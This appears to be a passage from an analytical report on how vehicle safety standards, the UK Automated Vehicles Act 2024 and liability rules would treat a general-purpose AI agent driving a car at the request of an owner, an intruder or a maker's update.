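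The reporting duties are more relevant. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) lists cybersecurity incidents, unauthorised modifications and driving outside the operating domain among the events that manufacturers must report, in some cases with a follow-up within 30 days. An authority could therefore learn of the ten-kilometre trip even though nothing went wrong on the road. The American reporting order covers only crashes, so the manufacturer would not have to report the same trip to NHTSA.

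According to Sandhu and colleagues, an automated vehicle must also allow its driving system to be shut down remotely and prevent anyone from reactivating it without authorisation. A shutdown should end the trip if the agent was driving by instructing the robotaxi's approved system, but it might make no difference if the agent was sending commands directly to the steering and brakes.

The vehicle's data recorder is similarly limited. It must store when the approved system was activated and deactivated. A proposal summarised by GlobalAutoRegs would make this information available on the vehicle's display. If the record showed that the approved system was off for the whole trip, investigators could rule it out as the driver, but they would need other evidence to identify who or what was driving.

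The UN framework also assumes that driving software does not learn on the road in ways that change its behaviour. A general-purpose agent that keeps notes between tasks might break that assumption, because those notes may change how it drives after it has been tested.

The table summarises how each text would treat the three versions of the case. For UL 4600 and the UN regulation, it assumes that the car is an automated vehicle.

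| Text | Who has duties | Owner invited the agent | Intruder sent it | Maker's update introduced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (2018) | Maker and suppliers | Usually not a malfunction | Usually not a malfunction | Malfunction, if the update contained an error |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Maker and suppliers | Foreseeable misuse, or abuse outside its scope | Outside its scope | Inadequate specification, if nobody set proper limits |
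| ISO/SAE 21434 (2021) | Maker and suppliers | Unclear if the owner's password was used | Attack | Not an attack, unless someone tampered with the update |
| UL 4600 (2023) | Developer of the vehicle | Misuse or unauthorised modification | Malicious interference | A change that the safety case should have covered |
| SAE J3016 (2021) | Nobody | No automation level; owner resembles a dispatcher | No automation level | Level depends on what the maker designed |
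| UN Regulation No. 185 (2026) | Maker | Reportable if it involved an unauthorised modification | Reportable cybersecurity incident | Failure in the maker's management of changes |

### The British offence

In Britain, *Automated Vehicles Act 2024, Section 53* (2024) creates an offence of using a vehicle on a road or in another public place when no individual is controlling it or in a position to do so. The offence does not apply if an authorised self-driving feature is engaged throughout and a licensed operator oversees the journey. The section did not take effect when the Act became law in May 2024, and the text published that year listed it as not yet in force.

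The offence does not depend on how the car drives, so a careful ten-kilometre trip with an unapproved agent could lead to up to two years in prison, a fine or both. The maximum prison term rises to five years if the vehicle seriously injures someone and to life if it kills someone. The text of these more serious offences doesn't mention bad driving either, only that the vehicle caused the harm while somebody was using it unlawfully.

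An owner who invited the agent would probably be guilty. The offence covers a person who uses a vehicle, or who causes or permits "another person" to use it. An AI agent is not a person, so prosecutors would have to show that the owner was using the car. That seems reasonable if the owner sent the car to the station. An owner who watched the journey on a phone with a stop button might argue that they were in a position of control, and a court would have to decide.

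An intruder who sent the agent could also be using the car, and would very likely have broken computer-crime laws too. The innocent owner probably wasn't using it. Even if they were, there is a defence for anyone who can prove that they did not know, and could not reasonably have known, that nobody was in control. The same defence covers someone who reasonably believed that the car had an authorised feature and a licensed operator, such as a passenger who got into what looked like a normal robotaxi.

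The offence is hard to apply to the maker's update because, although a company can commit crimes, it would be odd to say that a carmaker was using a customer's parked car. This matters less for an authorised vehicle, because authorisation identifies the organisation responsible for the system, as the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024) explain. An agent that nobody put forward for authorisation has no organisation identified as responsible for it.

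Other offences in the same part of the Act, *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), cover dangerous use, tampering and unsuitable parts. *Why is the AV Act important?*, a guide by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, describes offences of tampering with self-driving software or equipment and installing unauthorised software. These offences could apply to an owner or intruder who changed a self-driving vehicle so that the agent could drive it.

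### Who is liable elsewhere

Criminal law usually requires both a wrongful act and a guilty mind, and lawyers disagree about whose mind matters when a program acts. Singh and Singh (2025), in *Criminal Liability in AI-Enabled Autonomous Vehicles*, describe three models from the legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy:

- The program is a tool, and the person who used it committed the crime. This suits the intruder, and the owner who knowingly told the agent to drive.
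- A person who created or allowed the program is responsible for crimes that were a natural and probable result. This could reach a maker whose update gave an assistant control of the steering without any safeguards.
- The program itself is criminally responsible, if it has enough autonomy and moral agency. It is hard to see how a court could usefully punish it.

Civil law has little role after an uneventful trip, because nobody has suffered a loss. Suppose instead that the agent knocks down a cyclist in the ninth kilometre.

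In Germany, section 7 of the Road Traffic Act makes a car's keeper liable for the cyclist's injuries even if the keeper did nothing wrong. If somebody used the car without the keeper's knowledge and consent, that person is liable instead, but the keeper remains liable too if the keeper's carelessness made the use possible. A keeper who left the car's password on a public website might therefore have to pay for what an intruder's agent did. This helps the cyclist, who may never find the intruder but can usually find the keeper.

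A 2018 Act gives Britain a separate insurance scheme for automated vehicles. If such a vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer compensates the victim first and can then seek the money from whoever was responsible. Singh and Singh note that insurers can limit their liability after an unauthorised modification. That limit applies to harm suffered by people insured under the policy, so an injured stranger should still be compensated. But the scheme covers only vehicles officially classed as automated, so the cyclist hit by the family car would have to rely on ordinary motor insurance and negligence law, and the absence of a human driver could complicate the claim.

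If the maker's update caused the harm, the cyclist could also claim for a defective product. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. A manufacturer's liability isn't reduced just because someone else's act, such as a hack, also contributed to the harm. The directive can also treat a person who substantially modifies a product outside the maker's control as its manufacturer, so a business that sold cars with an agent added could be liable. It excludes free software supplied outside any commercial activity.

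China's road-testing rules, as Singh and Singh describe them, would be more lenient towards a company whose car an intruder had taken over. The company running a test is responsible for damage unless it can prove that an unavoidable event or a third party's intentional act caused it. India has no law specific to self-driving cars. Its Motor Vehicles Act assumes a human driver, who may be presumed responsible and could find it hard to prove that somebody hacked the car. That presumption could not apply if nobody was in the driving seat.

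American states vary too. Texas treats the owner of an engaged driving system as its operator. This rule would be simple to apply to a robotaxi running its own software, but harder to apply to an agent that nobody sold as a driving system and that a person might use through an online account without owning it.

### Whether there is a gap

There is arguably a gap in these documents, because no engineer following them would have to find out whether the agent can drive. Cybersecurity engineers would ask how it got in, functional safety engineers would check whether a component had failed, and the UN's assessors would examine only the system that the maker submitted for approval.

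Defenders of the present arrangement can answer that different causes need different remedies. A weak password and a faulty brake controller may both lead to a crash, but fixing one does not fix the other. On this view, the right response to an intruder is to keep it out, which ISO/SAE 21434 covers, so a carmaker does not need to know how well the intruder drives. ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 cover most mistakes a carmaker could introduce in an update.

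This answer is convincing for the intruder and the update, but much weaker when the owner invites the agent, because the standards may not cover that case. ISO 21448 may exclude it as abuse, the commands may count as coming from a trusted account under ISO/SAE 21434, and UL 4600 applies only if the car is already an automated vehicle. The British offence covers the owner, but only after the car has driven on the road and only if the police find out.

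The UN cybersecurity regulation also has a gap around fleet operators, which the United Kingdom raised in an April 2026 presentation summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2026). The regulation requires carmakers to manage risks from their suppliers, but it doesn't define how to manage risks from a robotaxi operator, because the operator is a customer. An attacker who hacked the operator could use its workstations to send the vehicles unauthorised requests. The UK suggested that carmakers identify these risks and tell operators what minimum security their workstations need.

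The UN working group's list of future topics, as recorded by GlobalAutoRegs, includes remote assistance and connectivity, which the first versions of the rules do not address. The group also wants to do more work on system updates and on how people deactivate an automated system.

Even a rule that required someone to test the agent would be hard to apply. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objects that the UN template introduces "behavioral competency" without defining a pass or specifying which authority decides. The alliance represents companies that would have to meet the requirement, so it has an interest in narrowing it, but the objection is fair. A regulator that cannot yet define a pass for a system with a cooperative maker will find it even harder to define one for an agent without a cooperative maker.

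Carmakers could deal with part of the gap without waiting for new standards. They could include in their hazard analyses a correctly authenticated command from a driver that nobody has assessed, and make one team responsible for that hazard. For a family car, it might be enough to design the owner's account so that it can never move the car on a public road, whoever or whatever is using it. Lawmakers could also require suppliers of general-purpose agents to prevent those agents from operating a vehicle's steering and brakes until somebody has assessed them as drivers.
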